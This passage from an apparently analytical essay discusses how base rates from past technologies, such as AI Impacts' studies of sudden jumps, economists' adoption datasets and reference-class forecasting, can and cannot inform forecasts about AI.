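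AI Impacts measured a jump by calculating how many years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, then subtracting the years it actually took. For example, the first superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance when cold enough, was discovered in 1911 and worked only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, an average rise of about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new material reached 93 kelvin, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. At the earlier rate, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years (58 / 0.41). It took one year, so the jump was 140 years.

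AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out. These are the totals for 38 trends in about 21 areas, from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020:

| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 |
|---|---|---|
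| At least 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 12 | 32% |

Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each one. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the atomic bomb.

The researchers went looking for jumps, so their count doesn't show that a third of technologies jump. They say it can serve only as a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends. The bound is loose partly because they followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

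The 32% also covers very long histories, some of them thousands of years. The trends each averaged about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or about a 2% chance over 20 years. An estimate of the chance that AI will jump in the next two decades should start nearer to 2% than 32%, even before correcting for how the researchers chose the trends. The 2% is rough too, because the average includes centuries with very few data points.

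Large jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship (11 of 16), than in trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job (none of six). Six trends is a small sample, but a sudden leap in one AI benchmark may likewise be weak evidence of how useful the system is. The investigation included two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in image recognition up to 2012, and found no jump of even ten years in either. For image recognition, though, it had only two years of earlier progress to compare with.

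### What the size of a jump depends on

The same event can look enormous or ordinary depending on the rate of progress a researcher compares it with. After 1986, the superconductor record rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year. At that rate, a gain of 58 kelvin is ten years of progress, and the jump shrinks from 140 years to 9. Nobody could have known the new rate in 1987, so AI Impacts was right to use the old one. But Grace thinks this event was less a jump than the start of faster progress, which would call for a different forecast.

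How far ahead of trend a technology appears also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were growing faster than exponentially, as Royal Navy records suggest.

Anyone who chose the measure after seeing the data could report the atomic bomb as either a huge leap or no progress at all. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that energy per kilogram of explosive jumped by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But a ton of TNT cost roughly $10,000 in 2014 prices, while the same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $17,000, or $111,000 with development costs included. AI Impacts calls the evidence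 on cost weak.

### Technologies that people held back from

AI Impacts also runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others or ethical concerns. The researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading. By late 2023 they had investigated three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed 11 more as plausible, among them airships and the genetic engineering of humans.

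The three are geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power in some countries, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and would cost about a thousandth of that. It concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. The main doubt it raises is whether anybody was tempted to pursue these technologies, because most of the benefits of a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public.

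The cases show that restraint is possible, which some people deny. They can't show how often people choose it, because the collection leaves out equally tempting technologies, such as leaded petrol, that people went ahead with despite similar worries.

### Data that people collected for other reasons

Economists have built much larger collections of technologies for reasons unrelated to jumps, disasters or AI. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) records how widely people used 104 technologies in 161 countries, going back to about 1800, with numbers from statistical yearbooks and agencies such as the World Bank. It includes technologies that were later replaced, such as sailing ships, telegrams and Bessemer steel, so it avoids the crudest form of survivorship bias.

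But a technology had to spread widely before anybody counted it. NBER's *Historical Cross-Country Technology Adoption (HCCTA) Dataset*, a related collection, covers "some of the major technologies" of the past 250 years, and technologies become major by succeeding. A random draw from Comin and Hobijn's list would also give a strange sample. Of its 104 entries, 44 are for health care, including hospital beds and hernia operations, and ten are for ships, because the list counts the number and tonnage of several types separately.

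In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used another collection, of 62 technologies, to compare rules for predicting how fast costs fall. They included every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of figures for both cost and production. That rule is clear and doesn't explicitly require success, but a product that flopped after three years can't meet it. Nagy and colleagues note that production rarely fell much in their data, as you'd expect if the flops are missing.

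Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with a similar set of 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. One was nuclear electricity, which had become two or three times as expensive. Dropping them suited a study of technologies that improve, but a reader who took the remaining 53 as typical would conclude that technologies always get cheaper. Of the original 66, 80% clearly did.

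Each collection leaves out a different kind of failure:

| Collection | How a technology gets in | Failures it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, sudden jumps | Somebody suggests it and a record of its progress survives | Those that never set a record |
| AI Impacts, technologies not pursued | Somebody thinks of a temptation that people resisted | Those that people pursued and could not make work |
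| Comin and Hobijn | Agencies or yearbooks counted it across countries | Those that too few people used |
| Nagy and colleagues | Ten unbroken years of cost and production data survive | Those that makers soon abandoned |

The first collection includes some commercial failures, such as the *Great Eastern*, which lost money for years but qualifies because it set a record. The American nuclear-powered aircraft would be missing from all four collections.

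Newer work uses better data, mostly for climate policy. Nemet, Greene and colleagues built the *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset* (2023), which gives yearly adoption figures for a varied set of technologies. In 2026 Greene, Gidden and colleagues used an expanded version to study how the traits of technologies and countries affect adoption speed. There seems to be no comparable study from 2025 or 2026 that samples technologies to forecast AI or choose policies for it.

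### Sampling early warnings

Such a study could measure how often early warnings of serious harm proved right. The researchers could take the warnings from an existing set of reports instead of searching old newspapers for them. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from the early 1970s until 1995, published about 750 reports on subjects such as nuclear war, genetic engineering and coal pipelines. Enough time has passed to check most of their warnings.

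The researchers would first state the question precisely. They might count only warnings that a technology could kill at least 100 people, or do $1 billion of damage, within 20 years. They would also have to define a single technology, so that five reports on nuclear power would not count as five cases. Any definition will be somewhat arbitrary. Publishing it in advance prevents the researchers from adjusting it to suit the result, and repeating the analysis with a second definition shows how much the choice matters.

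Next they would draw reports at random, or read all 750 if they had the resources. They would decide what to record about each warning before opening any reports. One group of coders would rate the strength of the early evidence from the report alone. A second group, without seeing those ratings, would find out what happened. If the first group knew the outcomes, hindsight bias would make the evidence look stronger for the warnings that came true.

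Coders can't forget history, however, and anyone who reads a warning about CFCs probably knows what happened. Removing the names of technologies would help a little. The researchers could also ask coders to guess each technology, then check whether the ratings differ when the guess is right. They would also publish every case they excluded, with the reason.

Suppose a random draw of reports yielded 100 warnings, with these invented results:

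| What happened | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Serious harm occurred | 20 |
| No serious harm, and nobody took precautions | 35 |
| No serious harm, after people took precautions | 15 |
| Still unclear | 30 |

At least 20% of the warnings were right. If all the unclear ones eventually come true and all the precautions were necessary, the figure is 65%. Among the 55 cases with a known result and no precautions, it is 36%, but that subset may also be misleading because people probably take precautions against the most likely dangers. Sampling error widens the range by up to about 9 percentage points at either end. Reading more reports would reduce that error but not the much larger gap between 20% and 65%.

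Even a range that wide would rule out both the claim that such warnings are nearly always wrong and the claim that they are nearly always right. These warnings would be on the list whether or not anyone later mocked them, unlike the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and colleagues reviewed.

Congressional committees asked for most of the reports, so the list omits dangers that didn't interest them. It also has nothing from before the office existed. A careful government agency is likely to be right more often than a newspaper, so its record would not show how often alarms in general are right. A list of warnings also leaves out harms that nobody foresaw.

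### Forecasting from similar cases

A researcher who has a base rate can use it as the starting point for a forecast. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued for this in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They distinguished between an inside view, in which people forecast by thinking through the details of their own plan, and an outside view, in which they look at how similar efforts turned out.

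Their example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team about similar groups. The expert, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

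Flyvbjerg, whose database of large projects provides base rates for cost overruns, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner picks a group of similar finished projects, finds how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and uses those overruns to raise the new estimate. In 2004 guidance for the British government, Flyvbjerg and colleagues calculated that rail planners should add 40% to their estimates for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for a four-in-five chance. That year, the 57% increase was applied to a planned tram line in Edinburgh, raising its basic estimate from £255 million to about £400 million. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million. Its route differed from the plan, so the comparison is loose, but the correction was in the right direction and much too small.

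Experiments give better evidence than stories like these. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish an assignment. Only about 30% finished by the time they had predicted, compared with about 60% of students who first had to connect the prediction to their past experience. Recalling past assignments without making that connection helped much less.

In a large forecasting tournament on world politics, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. The training covered reference classes along with several other techniques, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to reference classes. In the same year, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared methods on data from real projects and found that reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration best. The method therefore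 seems to work where there are many finished cases and a clear result to measure.

Farmer and Lafond applied much the same idea to technology. Most of their cost records are too short to show how reliable a forecast is, so they pretended to be at various dates in the past, forecast the costs of all 53 technologies, and pooled the errors. In the simplest version of their model, a forecast T years ahead, based on the last five yearly changes in cost, has an average squared error proportional to T + T²/5. This expression is 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 30 for a ten-year forecast, which is 25 times as large, so the typical error is five times as large.

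Using the records of 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. Panels have become far cheaper since, which fits the forecast but is only one result. By comparison, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. One weakness is that Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies using their complete records, while a forecaster in 1970 would not have known which ones to leave out.

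### Choosing among classes

Every case belongs to many reference classes, and the choice of class can change the estimated probability. For example, a warning about AI from an engineer at an AI company belongs with warnings about software, warnings from a technology's own developers and warnings about things with no close precedent. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this difficulty affects all the leading accounts of what probability means, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. He proposes treating probabilities as always relative to some condition. This clarifies what a statement of probability means, but leaves open which condition to use when making a decision.

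A forecaster can combine a broad class of cases with a narrow one. Suppose 20% of all the warnings in a large sample proved right, but 4 of the 8 warnings from developers did. The narrow class is more relevant, but eight cases is a small sample. If the forecaster treats the general rate as worth 20 cases, 4 of them right, the combined estimate is (4 + 4) / (20 + 8), or 29%. The choice of 20 is a judgement, though data can inform it. If success rates differ widely between groups of warnings, the general rate should get less weight.

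Forecasters can also test their choice of reference class by setting aside some old cases and checking which class best predicts their outcomes. This gives people who disagree something specific to argue about, which they lack when one cites the Montreal Protocol and the other cites the Baruch Plan. It doesn't answer Hájek's objection, because the class that worked best for old cases may be wrong for a new one.

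### Related technologies and rare disasters

A large sample can contain much less information than its size suggests, because technologies affect one another. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it ends at about the same time. An oil crisis the next year raised the cost of making many of these chemicals, which could have made dozens of forecasts wrong at once.

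By a standard statistical formula, if every pair among n cases has a correlation of r, the sample is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent cases. With 53 cases and a correlation of 0.1, that is 53 / 6.2, or between eight and nine. Researchers can group related technologies into families and treat each family as one unit, which makes the margin of error wider but more accurate.

Rare catastrophes are harder to study with a random sample because it can easily miss them. Even if none of 100 independent cases ended in catastrophe, the risk in each case could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Where harm is heavy-tailed, as with dam failures, a single case left out of the sample may have caused more harm than all the others combined.

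When a type of disaster is rare but has happened several times, researchers can improve on a simple random sample. Suppose 5 of 1,000 technologies caused a catastrophe. A random sample of 50 would miss all five about 77% of the time. The researchers could instead take all five and a random 50 of the other 995, counting each of the 50 as about 20 cases. They could then compare the two groups, for example by checking what share of each had drawn an early warning. This selects cases by outcome, but the researchers set the selection probabilities, so they can correct for them.

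No sampling design helps much in estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Even a sample of 1,000 technologies, none of which caused human extinction, would be consistent at 95% confidence with a risk of up to 0.3% per technology, which is far too high to be reassuring. Estimates of that risk have to come mainly from arguments about how the catastrophe would happen.

### If AI has no precedent

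The most basic objection is that AI doesn't belong in a class with earlier technologies, because it increasingly does research and they didn't. Farmer and Lafond assume that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, though at different speeds, but AI that improves itself might not.

This objection is stronger for some questions than for others. The builders of an AI data centre can forecast its cost from the record of other large construction projects. Researchers can compare the spread of AI through hospitals or schools with the spread of earlier tools, and check whether the comparison works. For example, *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, a 2026 study, tested its method on gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones, which have largely finished spreading. Researchers have no such record for predicting whether a system much more capable than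 people would obey them.

AI Impacts treats the base rate of jumps as a starting point, to be adjusted with evidence about AI itself. That seems right, and its own data include a case that called for an enormous adjustment. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half to twice the strength of TNT. Someone who used that record in 1940 to forecast the explosives of 1945 would have expected almost no change. But physicists had already measured the energy that a splitting uranium nucleus releases, and it was millions of times what a chemical reaction releases per atom. That measurement gave them a good reason to set the base rate aside, and one that other scientists could check.
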